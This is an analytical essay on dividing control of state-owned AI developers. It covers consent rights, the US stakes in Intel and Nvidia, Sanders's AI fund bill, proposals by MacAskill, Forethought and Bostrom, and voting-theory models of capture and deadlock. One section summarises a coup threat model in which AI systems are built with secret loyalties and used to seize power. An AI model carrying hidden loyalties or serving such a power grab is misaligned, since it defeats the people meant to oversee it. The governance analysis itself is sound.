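# Multi-party and supermajority control of state-owned AI developers

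## What it means to divide control of a state-owned AI developer

A publicly held AI developer is a company that builds advanced AI models and is at least partly owned by one or more states, or subject to their formal rights of direction. ("Publicly held" here refers to state ownership, not a stock-exchange listing.) None of the leading American AI laboratories is publicly held so far. But the US government has bought stakes in the chip industry that supplies them, and since June 2026 the US president has talked about buying stakes in the laboratories themselves. A state that buys such a stake has to decide who acts for it: the head of government, a ministry, the legislature, an independent board, or several of these together.

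Designs that divide control do so by assigning consent rights. A consent right is a formal power to stop a decision by withholding consent. Its holder, called the consent holder, may be a person, a political party, a branch of government, a second state or a body of trustees. These designs are also called "multi-key", after locks that open only when two people turn their keys.

Dividing control of a state-owned AI developer is meant to prevent capture, in which one faction, official or interest controls the company's decisions for its own ends. In an ordinary state company, capture tends to mean jobs for friends and contracts for donors. Capture of an AI developer is more dangerous, and at the extreme, some argue that a leader with sole command of its systems could use them to seize power. The opposite concern is that requiring several parties to consent will paralyze the company or push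 influence into channels where nobody is accountable for it.

### What there is to control

The board of an AI developer appoints and dismisses the chief executive, and often approves other senior appointments, such as the heads of research and security. It also approves budgets, a large share of which goes to chips and data centres. Some of that money pays for training runs, in which thousands of chips work for weeks or months to produce a new model. Whoever approves a training run therefore has a say in what the company's systems will be able to do a year later.

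The developer then decides whether to release a finished model to the public, to selected customers or to nobody. It also sets the rules the model follows, including which requests it refuses and whose instructions prevail when two users want different things. Staff can train these rules into a model. They can also add standing instructions to a model already in service, which takes minutes and leaves no trace that an outsider would notice. Finally, the developer decides who gets access to which version. An intelligence agency, for example, might receive one with fewer safeguards than the public version.

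Divided control depends on custody of the model weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. There are often hundreds of billions of them, but they fit on storage that one person can carry. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without the developer's permission and retrain it to drop the rules its makers gave it. A board vote cannot recover a copy once someone has taken it. A minister with a private copy does not need the board's votes, so consent rights over release, rules and access are only as effective as the arrangements for custody of the weights.

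Each decision also has a default outcome, which is what happens if the required consent is not given. The drafters of a company's statutes can choose this default, and their choice matters as much as the number of votes required.

| Decision | Usual default outcome without consent |
|---|---|
| Dismissing the chief executive | The incumbent stays |
| Filling a vacant post | A caretaker serves, or the post stays empty |
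| Approving the budget | Last year's budget continues, or spending stops |
| Starting a training run | The run does not begin |
| Halting a training run | The run continues |
| Releasing a model | The older model stays in service |
| Changing the rules a model follows | The old rules stay in force |
| Granting access | The applicant goes without |
| Copying the weights to a new site | The weights stay where they are |

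When members cannot agree on a budget, the default rule strongly affects their bargaining power. If last year's budget rolls over, members who prefer the status quo can wait. If spending stops instead, the members who mind a shutdown least have the most bargaining power.

### Appointments, decisions and the power to stop

Holders of a consent right over appointments use it every few years and need no technical knowledge to do so. They have to trust the person they approve, because a chief executive settles hundreds of matters that consent holders never see. If the appointee later turns out to favour one faction, those who approved the appointment have no further leverage unless they can also remove the appointee.

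Consent rights over decisions let their holders block a training run or release directly, but exercising them takes more ongoing work. The holders need information, people able to judge it, and the capacity to answer within days. They also need definitions that are hard to evade. Management can avoid a vote on "large training runs" by splitting one run into several smaller ones, or avoid a vote on a release by calling it a "limited preview" even though it reaches a million users. Each vote also gives members a chance to bargain for unrelated benefits. One member might approve a new model in exchange for a data centre in their home region.

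The power to stop something also differs from the power to start it. The US government's "golden share" in U.S. Steel allows it to veto some corporate decisions, as CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* explains. A veto cannot by itself make a steel company build a mill, but its holder can offer not to use it in return for a mill, and so gain some power to direct the company.

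Drafters who write a single supermajority rule for all "major decisions" tend to miss that it lets a minority block safety measures as well as risky releases. If releasing and withdrawing a model each take four votes out of five, any two members can keep a dangerous model off the market, but any two can also block its withdrawal once it has been released. Requiring four votes to release a model and only two to pause it can avoid this problem, though two members could then use the pause as a bargaining chip in an unrelated dispute.

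### A board of five

Suppose the governing party named three members of a state-owned developer's five-member board and the opposition named two. Replacing the chief executive takes four votes, so four is the threshold, the number of votes needed to act. The blocking minority, the smallest group able to stop a decision, is therefore two.

Under a simple majority rule, the governing party's three members could legally capture the developer by installing an ally on their first day. The four-vote rule requires them to win over at least one opposition member. The two sides may then settle on a candidate both can accept, as the drafters hoped.

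If the board deadlocks below the threshold, the default outcome prevails and the incumbent stays. That does little harm if the incumbent is competent and independent. But an incumbent who is already the governing party's ally needs only two friendly votes out of five to keep the job, and has three. The rule that protects the company from capture therefore also makes capture hard to reverse.

Parties that share control of a board may divide posts and benefits among themselves instead of checking one another, a practice known as shared capture. On a five-member board, for example, the governing party might take the chief executive's post while the opposition gets the head of research and a say over data-centre contracts, and all five members vote yes. Italians call this *lottizzazione*, a word they use especially about their public broadcaster, RAI. Shared capture makes it hard to judge such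 boards by their records, because it looks the same as consensus in the minutes.

The last possibility is deniable influence, which means steering a company through channels that leave no formal decision for which anyone can be held to account. Suppose the governing party is one vote short of replacing the chief executive and gives up. A minister instead telephones the company and mentions a power permit it is waiting for, and a week later the company changes its model's rules.

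Changing only the default can change who has the advantage, even with the same board and the same four-vote threshold. If the chief executive's term ends on 30 June unless four members vote for reappointment, the two opposition members can remove the chief executive by withholding their votes. If the statute also lets the minister name a caretaker, the governing party regains the advantage, because its three members can reject every candidate and get a leader whom the minister picked alone.

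Other devices affect who sits on the board. A party-balance rule limits how many board members can belong to the same political party. An independent trustee has legal powers over the company but holds no financial stake in it and does not take orders from its owners or managers.

### What Washington owns

The American portfolio has grown so quickly that figures become outdated within months. In June 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimated that the administration held stakes in roughly 20 private companies. Gioino (2026) called that number contested in *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI*. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* put the October total at 43 announced deals, 14 of them in semiconductors. By early December Cato's count had reached 41, according to CBS News. The counts differ partly because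 Mint counted deals while Cato counted companies, and because some deals involve only warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. Most of the quantum-computing investments on the October list had not yet closed.

Tad DeHaven, a Cato analyst, told CBS News that the administration had built this portfolio without congressional approval, so one branch of government controls all of it. Control within that branch is scattered among "many dealmakers and no chief investment officer", according to Mint's account of the views of Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations. Democrats won control of Congress in the November midterms, and DeHaven expects them to look into the stakes in 2027. Reviewing deals after they are made would give Congress much less control than a right to consent to them beforehand.

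The largest holding is in Intel, the chip maker, and Trump has held up the deal as a model. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to the US securities regulator, the Commerce Department agreed in August 2025 to release about $8.9 billion in federal funding, and in exchange Intel agreed to issue the department up to 433.3 million shares. In its press release, Intel put the stake at 9.9% and described it as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights.

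The department must vote its shares for the board's nominees and proposals, and against whatever the board does not recommend. It may vote freely when a proposal would breach the agreement, hinder Intel in meeting its obligations under it, or seriously harm Intel's relationship with the US government. The last exception is broad and would plausibly cover a shareholder motion to stop selling to the Pentagon. Even then, the department cannot block a proposal alone with a tenth of the votes, so the state has some influence but no consent right. The warrants come closer to a consent right. They allow the department to buy up to 240.5 million more shares at $20 each, but only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business, which manufactures chips, drops below 51%. Intel can still sell the foundry, but its other shareholders would be diluted if the department then exercised the warrants.

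On paper, the deal strengthens Intel's sitting directors, who can count on nearly a tenth of the votes in most contests. Intel warned investors that this would reduce other stockholders' influence. It also warned that the government has substantial powers over the laws and regulations that affect the company, and that the agreement binds only the Commerce Department, not other agencies or branches.

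The courts are now considering how Intel came to sign. Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, quotes board materials from an unsealed shareholder lawsuit. The materials say that a Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's chief financial officer not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", and that the officer heard rejection would "have consequences". The Daily Beast's *Trump Team's Secret Ultimatum Exposed in Court* reports that Intel's lawyers dispute the suit's account and maintain that the company negotiated a mutually beneficial agreement. Full notes of the meetings remain under seal, and Stan (2026), in *'Rejection will have consequences'*, gives the hearing date as 10 December 2026.

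If the materials are accurate, this is close to a textbook case of deniable influence, because Intel's directors made the formal decision and the message behind it stayed out of public view for more than a year. But the episode concerns how the state obtained its stake, so it is not evidence that the state has since used the stake to steer the company.

A government can influence a company without owning any shares in it, as happened at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. In November 2026, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, 11 days after he had resigned in a scandal with national-security implications. The board had at first turned down his offer to return. "The board decided to do what we wanted to do," President Trump told CNBC (quoted in The Straits Times' *Nvidia's board was no match for Trump or Jensen Huang's backers*). Mollman, in *Donald Trump's Role in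 Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*, adds that the vote was unanimous and that the company cited input from senior levels of the US government without identifying the officials. Trump claimed credit on television, so the influence was informal but not deniable.

Requiring four in five directors to agree, or even all of them, offers no protection when every director feels the same pressure to approve. Supermajorities help only if some of those whose consent is required can safely refuse, which depends on who appoints them, who can dismiss them and what else the government can do to them.

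Trump has since floated a government stake in Nvidia as well. As of early December, he had not raised the idea with the company. The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* notes that it is unclear how the government would acquire a stake, since Nvidia has received no grants comparable to those Intel turned into shares.

### Stakes in the AI developers themselves

On 5 June 2026 Trump said the government might take direct stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Days earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed public ownership of half the stock of the largest AI firms, with votes and board seats (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, objected that nationalization would speed up a fusion of corporations and government that was already under way.

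In April, OpenAI proposed its own version, a "public wealth fund" that would invest in AI companies and distribute the proceeds to citizens, The Financial Express reports. In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that each leading AI company contribute 5% of its equity, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. Citizens would gain when the companies gain but would have no control over them, and the plan would not change who approves a training run.

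In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) argues that a ring-fenced fund should hold any state stake, separate from the ministries that regulate or buy AI. He would cap or suspend the stake's votes, and either avoid board seats or give them to independent fiduciaries with a narrow financial mandate. He worries that a state with political control could end up deciding what the models may say.

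Kalash concedes that even a passive state owner may hesitate to investigate a company it profits from. According to Quartz, Senator Elizabeth Warren fears that a government with money in OpenAI or Anthropic would be tempted to go easy on safety rules before a crash and to rescue the companies during one. Taking away the government's votes would not remove that temptation. The Intel case suggests a further difficulty, since whatever pressure the government applied there came before it owned any shares.

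No stake in these three developers had become public by early December. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* quotes Trump's answer to TIME magazine about the idea, "I might". It also cites a Reuters source who said in July that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration. At the end of September, several AI companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, outside audits and security that did not involve any transfer of shares.

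Kalash cites reports that India's government could take a small stake in Sarvam AI, a leading Indian developer, in return for public support. Sarvam is a private company under its own board. A small stake would not change that, because Indian company law requires three quarters of the votes cast to pass the most important shareholder resolutions, so a shareholder needs more than a quarter to block one alone. Abu Dhabi's government went further and set up its own developer in 2020, the Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models. The institute is the applied-research arm of the Advanced Technology Research Council, a government body. It is formally controlled by a single government, which needs no outside party's consent.

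## The proposals and whose agreement they require

The most detailed plans for sharing control of advanced AI date from 2025 and 2026. They include a US Senate bill, a draft treaty for an international AI project, a report on how to stop leaders from using AI to seize power, and a working paper that proposes leaving AI developers under the control of shareholders around the world. No government has adopted any of them. Readers can tell from the texts what the drafters intended, and sometimes what they overlooked, but not how the resulting bodies would behave.

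### Half the stock and seven commissioners

Senator Bernie Sanders, who had called for public ownership of AI, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825) in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. The Senate sent it to the Finance Committee, and it had gone no further by August, according to BillTrack50's tracking page, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). Sanders will have to reintroduce the bill for the new Congress to consider it in 2027.

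The bill would impose a one-time tax of 50%, payable in stock, on companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI. That covers developers of large models, data-centre operators, and makers of AI chips or advanced robots. A company with other businesses would have to separate them from its AI business within 90 days.

Companies would pay with new shares. *An End to AI Competition*, a critical analysis from the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to issue another 100 to give the state half of the new total. The same rule applies to each class of shares, so it would also dilute the shares with extra votes that let some founders control their companies. A founder with 60% of the votes would drop to 30%, while the new state fund would hold 50%.

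With half the votes, the fund could block any shareholder resolution that needs a majority. It could usually pass resolutions too, despite being just short of a majority, because some of the other shareholders would not vote or would side with it. A company that underpaid the tax would owe enough extra stock to bring the state's stake to 60%.

A new body inside the Treasury, the Independent Commission for Democratic AI, would cast the fund's votes. The President would nominate its seven members from lists that congressional leaders supply, and the Senate would confirm them. For five of the seats, the leader who writes the list must first consult the chair and ranking minority member of a relevant committee.

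| Seat | Who supplies the list | Committee whose leaders the list-maker consults |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Senate majority leader | None |
| Vice-chair | Speaker of the House | None |
| Labour | Senate majority leader | Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions |
| Fund management | Speaker of the House | House Ways and Means |
| AI expertise | Senate majority leader | Senate Commerce, Science and Transportation |
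| Privacy | Speaker of the House | House Judiciary |
| Public safety or national security | Senate majority leader | Senate Armed Services |

Sanders's office promised in its press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, that nominees would come from a "list of bipartisan names provided by Congress." But both people who write the lists lead majorities. The minority leaders supply no names, and a majority leader who consults a ranking member can ignore the advice. The bill also sets no minimum length for a list, so a leader could send the President a single name.

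Other drafters in the same Congress gave the minority a larger role. Congress Docket's *A bill to establish the Economy of the Future Commission* would have minority leaders choose four of the commission's ten voting members. At first, a quorum would be seven, so the majority leaders' six appointees could not do business alone.

Sanders's party-balance rule allows at most four of the seven commissioners to belong to the same party. The bill sets no quorum or voting threshold. When a statute is silent on these points, American courts generally presume that a majority of the members makes a quorum and that a majority of those present decides. Under that presumption, four commissioners from one party, voting together, could pass any measure without the other three, who could not prevent a quorum by staying away.

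The party-balance rule therefore does not give members from outside the largest party a veto. It ensures that a full commission has at least three such members, who can read the papers, object and tell others what they saw. For them to have a veto, the number of votes needed for a decision would have to exceed the cap on members from one party. Sanders could do this by requiring five votes out of seven, or by keeping majority rule and lowering the cap to three. Even then, the opposition might not hold the veto, since a President could satisfy the cap by appointing independents who share his views.

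The appointment process offers a stronger check, but only under divided government. If one party holds the White House and both chambers of Congress, its leaders write the lists, its President nominates and its senators confirm. If the bill had been law this winter, Democratic leaders would be preparing to write the lists from January, and a Republican President would have to choose from them. Each party would then need the other's agreement, though the next election could remove that requirement.

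The timing of appointments adds to the risk because all commissioners serve five years and the bill does not stagger their terms. A party in full control at the start could fill four seats at once and keep them past the next presidential election. The President could dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and how well this protects commissioners depends on the courts. If the President and the Senate could not agree on nominees, the seats would stay empty. The bill provides no caretaker and does not specify who would then vote half the stock of the AI industry.

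The conflict-of-interest rules protect the commission from the industry more than from the government. Commissioners may not own AI stocks, may not have worked for an AI company in the two years before their appointment, and may not work for one in the five years after they leave. But nothing bars serving officials from the commission. The bill grants daily pay only to commissioners who are not already federal employees, which implies that federal employees could serve. A summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* promises a commissioner with "AI safety expertise", but the bill's looser requirement for that seat is experience in developing, deploying or governing AI systems.

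### How the commission would direct a company

The bill does not list training runs or model releases among the decisions that need the commission's consent. The commission would influence these decisions through the directors its shares allow it to place on each company's board. These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could do so at the expense of the company's other owners, who could not sue them for it.

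The commission would have to publish every quarter how it voted its shares. This would make deniable influence harder at shareholder meetings, but boards make most decisions about AI models. The bill requires an annual report on the actions of "each commissioner serving on the board of directors" of an AI company, but another clause forbids commissioners to serve on such boards, so the reporting requirement covers nobody. This is probably a drafting error and would be easy to fix. As written, though, the bill would not require the commission to disclose what its directors did about a training run.

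American Action Forum objects that government directors would pursue political agendas and that companies would compete for good relations with the White House. It adds that fear of retribution could sway the remaining directors, which is plausible after what happened at Nvidia. Its most serious objection is to common ownership, because one commission would own half of every large AI company in the country. Sanders would forbid the commission to coordinate competitors, but American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when all the directors have to pursue the same goals.

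The same feature matters even more for the risk of capture. Anyone who wanted to control American AI today would have to win over the boards of several rival companies, while under the bill they would need four commissioners. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) criticizes the bill for creating a new regulatory regime, but a regulator can usually only forbid activities, and the commission's directors could also start them.

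Sanders replied to such worries by comparing the commission with the present. He said its decisions "will be accountable to the public, which we do not have right now" (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). He wants the public to be able to refuse harmful AI developments, including decisions that cause widespread job losses. This is a fair answer to people who prefer the status quo, in which the public has no vote. But it doesn't justify requiring only four votes, since requiring five would give the public the same stake with less risk of capture by one party.

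### MacAskill's nine founders

An international project could go further by requiring the consent of several countries. The philosopher William MacAskill sketches one in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cost-effectively than human experts. He calls the project "Intelsat for AGI" after the organisation that governments set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites.

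The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and ban frontier training runs outside the project. Countries would vote in proportion to their equity. The US would get 52%, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that agreed not to train frontier models themselves. Later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23% in stages, but companies would get no votes.

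Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the US could make them alone and no coalition could make them without the US. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These include when to deploy a model, whether to release its weights, and what goes into the "model spec", the document that sets out how the model should behave.

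If every share carries a vote, the US needs another 14.7 percentage points to reach two thirds. The other eight founders have 15 between them, so the nine together have 67%, a third of a point more than they need. They could outvote the rest of the world if they all agreed, but otherwise they would need support from elsewhere. If the eight had equal shares, each would hold just under 1.9%, so losing any one of them would leave the founders short.

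If companies buy the 23%, however, only the other 77 points carry votes. The US has 52 of them, or 67.5%, which passes the two-thirds test without any other member. MacAskill also leaves it unclear whether the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes, since some of those countries would not be members. The table shows how the result depends on who buys the 23% and whether the 10% carries votes.

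| Points that carry votes | US share of votes | Extra points the US needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| 90: founders and countries that bought the 23% | 57.8% | 8 |
| 77: founders and countries in good standing | 67.5% | None |
| 67: founders only | 77.6% | None |

These figures assume that non-voting shares don't count toward the total. If drafters instead required two thirds of all equity, non-voting shares would have the same effect as votes against, and the US would need 14.7 more percentage points in every row.

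In the 77-point case, the US would lose its two-thirds supermajority if countries rather than companies bought just over one of the 23 points. But it might have that supermajority at the beginning, whoever the eventual buyers are, because the project would sell the 23% in stages and unsold shares cannot vote. The early period matters most for the model spec, since later models may inherit what the first members write into it.

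Whenever the US has two thirds of the votes, only the founders' rule restrains it. The US would have to persuade five other founders, and any four of the nine could block a major decision, even if they held only a few per cent of the equity between them. This gives small states a strong consent right, but it is also an obvious source of deadlock.

The draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix leaves this rule out. Major decisions, including amendments to the treaty, need only two thirds of the vote share, so in the 77-point case the US could rewrite the treaty alone. The main proposal would also split the encrypted model weights among the founders and give all of them access to shutdown switches in the data centres, but the appendix omits both of these technical safeguards. MacAskill introduces the appendix as a fuller version of his proposal, so the omissions are probably oversights. He describes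 the piece as work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong. Still, in a signed treaty these omissions would remove most of the protection against the largest member.

Even in the main proposal, some important decisions need only a simple majority. MacAskill does not list the budget, the choice of chief executive or the start of an individual training run as major decisions. The draft treaty requires a supermajority to agree a "responsible scaling policy", a set of safety conditions for building more capable models, which would limit training indirectly. Within that policy, the US could decide by itself what to train and when.

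One of MacAskill's arguments for a coalition is that few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, so the median leader in a group is much less likely to want it than a leader picked at random. This is a good argument for a body in which the median member decides. It is weaker when one government has 52% of the votes, because that government decides every ordinary question and the others are protected only if its leader does not want to become a dictator.

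The strongest objection to the plan is that a US government expecting to reach AGI first has little reason to accept any limits from countries with 15% of the equity. MacAskill replies that the US would gain money, talent and a secure supply of chips, and that the other founders could threaten to withhold equipment that chip makers need or to build a rival project. He concedes that such threats seem unlikely today but expects governments to behave differently once they believe AGI is close. He adds that the threats need not be very credible, because the US would give up so little. The reply is reasonable, but if the US gives up so little, the plan's checks on it are weaker.

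### Sharing access as well as votes

MacAskill's project would have a monopoly on frontier AI, which he values because a developer without rivals is freer to slow down. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), an earlier Forethought report, emphasises the dangers of such centralisation.

The report starts from the fact that even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Advanced AI systems that obey one person could replace many of them. The people who build AI systems could also give them secret loyalties, which the systems could pass on to successors they help build. A small group could also keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan strategy, hack military networks or design weapons. The report concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in these fields, which Forethought considered plausible within five to ten years.

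Forethought proposes giving several actors the means to notice and resist an attempted coup. Some would get consent rights. For example, contracts between AI companies and governments could let either side veto especially dangerous projects. Others would get information about what the systems can do and who is using them. Forethought would also give company boards, auditors, legislators from several parties and officials from allied governments access to the systems themselves. Unless a system is safe enough for the public, these people would have the same access to it as the head of state.

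Giving the opposition access to a model and its logs protects against capture differently than giving it a vote. Suppose a president asks a state-owned developer's best model for a legal pretext to postpone an election. Opposition board members might be entitled to block a model's release, but they would have no say over this request and might never hear of it. If opposition legislators can use the same model, they can ask it how to defeat the plan. If they can also read the logs, they can find out who made the request. Access doesn't depend on a vote, so it avoids deadlock, but it doesn't let anyone block the request in advance.

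Sharing some military and cyber capabilities widely could let terrorists or hostile states misuse them, so Forethought would restrict these to a limited group and have several bodies monitor their use. That group should never shrink to one person, because the risk of a coup would then be very high. Forethought would share tools for political strategy much more widely.

A leader who wants to seize power could first remove the safeguards. Forethought acknowledges this risk and offers three replies. Some measures, such as technically enforced terms of service and government oversight, cannot be removed by any one person. Others become harder to remove once people see that they work and have few drawbacks. Many leaders would consider a coup only if they saw a clear opportunity, and the safeguards might prevent one from arising.

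The first reply matters most for a state-owned developer, but state ownership also weakens it. A contract between a company and a government restrains the government only if the company can refuse to change the terms. If ministers appoint the company's directors, they effectively control both sides of the contract. The veto then has to belong to consent holders whom the ministers do not control. Forethought prefers public-private partnerships to nationalisation, and would avoid a single centralised project unless other risks made it necessary. If governments create such a project anyway, Forethought wants legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries to oversee it.

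### Shareholders around the world

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a model that relies on property rights instead of a new public body. One or more ordinary companies would develop AGI, and people, pension funds and governments around the world would buy their shares. Bostrom says the status quo resembles this model, though imperfectly. He is not strongly committed to the model but thinks it is useful to have it worked out for comparison.

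In his main example, a single American company, "AGI Corp", leads the field. Foreign governments may buy its shares, perhaps up to 20% per country. The US government can still regulate the company, stop it from selling unsafe products and halt development of more advanced models. But the government promises not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreign owners to sell. To make those promises harder to break, the company spreads its data centres over several countries, whose governments could seize them as a last resort.

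This leaves two main parties whose agreement is required. The company decides what to build and sell, and the host government can forbid it. Neither can deploy a model unless the other at least tolerates it. A fully state-owned developer lacks this check because its owner and its regulator are the same government. Sanders's bill would weaken the check by giving a government commission half the votes in companies the government regulates. The bill's stock tax is also the kind of measure Bostrom wants governments to rule out.

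Bostrom expects the owners to defend the arrangement because they profit from it. A politician with AGI shares in a pension fund, or a foreign state with a large holding, would have a reason to oppose expropriation. Bostrom argues that courts and governments have long experience protecting property, whereas a scheme invented for AGI might collapse under pressure. He also thinks his model could be ready sooner than a treaty.

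Wide shareholding can still leave control with a few shareholders. Bostrom suggests share classes with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share, and would give some of the most powerful shares to "key parties". If a company had only 1-vote and 1,000-vote shares, and the 1,000-vote shares made up just over 0.1% of its stock, anyone who owned all of them could outvote everybody else. A 20% cap on a country's shareholding would not prevent this, because it limits shares and not votes. Bostrom stresses that his numbers are only illustrations and that both profits and votes should ideally be widely spread, but he sets no rule to ensure that they are.

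The more familiar complaint is about inequality, since rich people own most shares and would have most of the influence. Bostrom replies that a project owned by the US government would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. He compares the two forms of ownership using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one person owns everything. He puts it at roughly 0.90 to 0.92 for global stock ownership, and about 0.96 for an American project in which all Americans had equal stakes and nobody else had any.

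The comparison is useful for profits but much less so for power. Small shareholders seldom coordinate and often do not vote, and different share classes could concentrate control far more than the Gini coefficient for stock ownership indicates. Americans can vote out a government that runs a national project badly, which gives them influence that the figure of 0.96 does not measure. But Bostrom points out that democratic control of such a project is far from certain. During the Second World War, only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Harry Truman did not learn of it until he became president.

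The larger problem for his model is the host government. Nvidia has shareholders all over the world and the US government owns no stake in it, yet its board reversed its decision about its chief executive after pressure from Washington. Many investors may have wanted him back too, so the pressure may not have been what changed the board's mind. But a government that controls export licences, contracts and investigations can punish a company for refusing its demands without taking anyone's shares. Laws against expropriation would not stop that, and a company's foreign owners might prefer a compliant board to a costly fight.

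## What voting theory predicts about capture and deadlock

Sanders's commission would probably decide by four votes out of seven, while major decisions under MacAskill's proposal would need two thirds of the votes and the support of six of nine founders. Economists and political scientists have studied how to choose such thresholds since at least the 1960s. Their results depend on assumptions about how members vote, who appoints them and what they want. Several of these results no longer hold when one government controls the whole body.

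### The price of agreement

Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, ask which voting rule a person would choose for a group before knowing what it will vote on. One consideration is the expected harm from other members' decisions that go against the person's interests, which would be greatest if any single member could commit the whole group. For example, residents who could each order road repairs at public expense would order too many, because their neighbours would pay most of the bill. The expected harm falls as more members have to agree and reaches zero under unanimity, since nobody has to accept a loss.

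The second cost is that of reaching agreement, which rises with the threshold and climbs steeply near the top. As long as the group can do without some members, anyone who asks too much for a vote loses the deal to somebody else. Near unanimity the group has nobody else to turn to, so each member can hold out for more, and the most stubborn do best. Buchanan and Tullock include the value of bargains that never happen, so deadlock is part of this cost. The best threshold minimizes the sum of the two costs.

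The best threshold varies with the decision, and nothing in the argument favours a simple majority. When outvoted members could lose a great deal, requiring near-unanimity may be worth the extra bargaining. Buchanan and Tullock give the example of zoning boards, which may need the consent of nearly all the neighbours before they change how a plot may be used. An AI developer might need a similar rule for giving a security service its own copy of the model weights, but would not need one for setting the office budget.

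The voting rule also affects whether the state should own the developer. Buchanan and Tullock show that collective control may beat private control only within a range of voting thresholds. Below that range, people have more to fear from being outvoted than from a private owner. Above it, bargaining uses up the gains from collective control. Someone could therefore reasonably support state ownership under a five-of-seven rule and oppose it under a four-of-seven rule.

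This reasoning assumes that people cannot predict which side of future votes they will be on. Buchanan and Tullock concede that their analysis has little relevance where society is split into predictable coalitions and one of them has a clear advantage when the rules are written. A governing party that appoints four of seven commissioners is close to that case, because it knows it will be on the winning side under a four-vote rule. The trade-off is therefore more useful for recommending a threshold than for predicting which one a government will choose.

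### Veto players

In *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), the political scientist George Tsebelis defines a "veto player" as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. A ministry with a consent right is a veto player, but a single trustee under a five-of-seven rule is not. Tsebelis predicts less policy change when there are more veto players, when their views are further apart, and when any that are groups are more united.

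Suppose three consent holders must agree on how cautious a developer's release policy should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. The ministry prefers 3, the legislature 5 and an allied government 8, and each wants the policy as close as possible to that number. If the policy is now 6, the ally will reject any reduction and the ministry will reject any increase. The same applies to every policy between 3 and 8. A policy of 1 could still change, because all three would prefer 3.

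A fourth consent holder at 6 would make no difference, since the ministry and the ally already block everything it would block. One at 10 would extend the deadlocked range, which would then run from 3 to 10. Counting consent rights therefore overstates the protection they give when their holders have similar preferences.

Deadlock also gives power to anyone who can act without joint consent. If the chief executive can set the release policy and only a joint decision can reverse it, any choice from 3 to 8 will stand. According to Ganghof's *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* (2003), Tsebelis links the potential for policy change to the independence of the bureaucracy, among other things. In a company, management is the equivalent of the bureaucracy. A minister who cannot get a new policy past the other consent holders can instead privately pressure the chief executive, and the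 consent holders will be too divided to reverse the result. Adding consent rights can therefore make deniable influence more effective.

The example assumes that consent holders care only about policy and cannot buy one another's agreement. It also does not show whether change would be desirable. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) says he does not aim to show which institutions are better.

### Seven trustees

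The voting threshold affects the risk of capture. Suppose seven trustees control a developer, and each has an independent 0.2 probability of secretly serving a captor. The captor can force through a decision that every honest trustee opposes if enough trustees are captured to meet the threshold, and can stop a decision that every honest trustee supports if enough are captured to form a blocking minority.

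The probability of exactly *k* captured trustees is C(7,*k*) × 0.2^*k* × 0.8^(7−*k*), where C(7,*k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* trustees out of seven. For four trustees, this is 35 × 0.0016 × 0.512, or about 2.87%. Adding the probabilities for five (0.43%), six (0.04%) and seven (0.001%) gives a 3.3% chance that the captor has at least four votes.

| Votes needed to act | Captured votes needed to force or block | Chance the captor can force action | Chance the captor can block action |
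|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 4 or 4 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 5 of 7 | 5 or 3 | 0.5% | 14.8% |
| 6 of 7 | 6 or 2 | 0.04% | 42.3% |
| 7 of 7 | 7 or 1 | 0.001% | 79.0% |

Raising the threshold from four votes to five lowers the chance of forced action by 2.9 percentage points and raises the chance of blocked action by 11.5, which is four times as much. So the change is worthwhile only if forced action would do more than four times as much harm as blocked action. That ratio must exceed 64 to justify going from five votes to six, and 1,024 to justify going from six to seven. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model might justify requiring six votes, because nobody could get them back. An ordinary budget would hardly justify requiring five, because blocking it could do as much damage as forcing it through.

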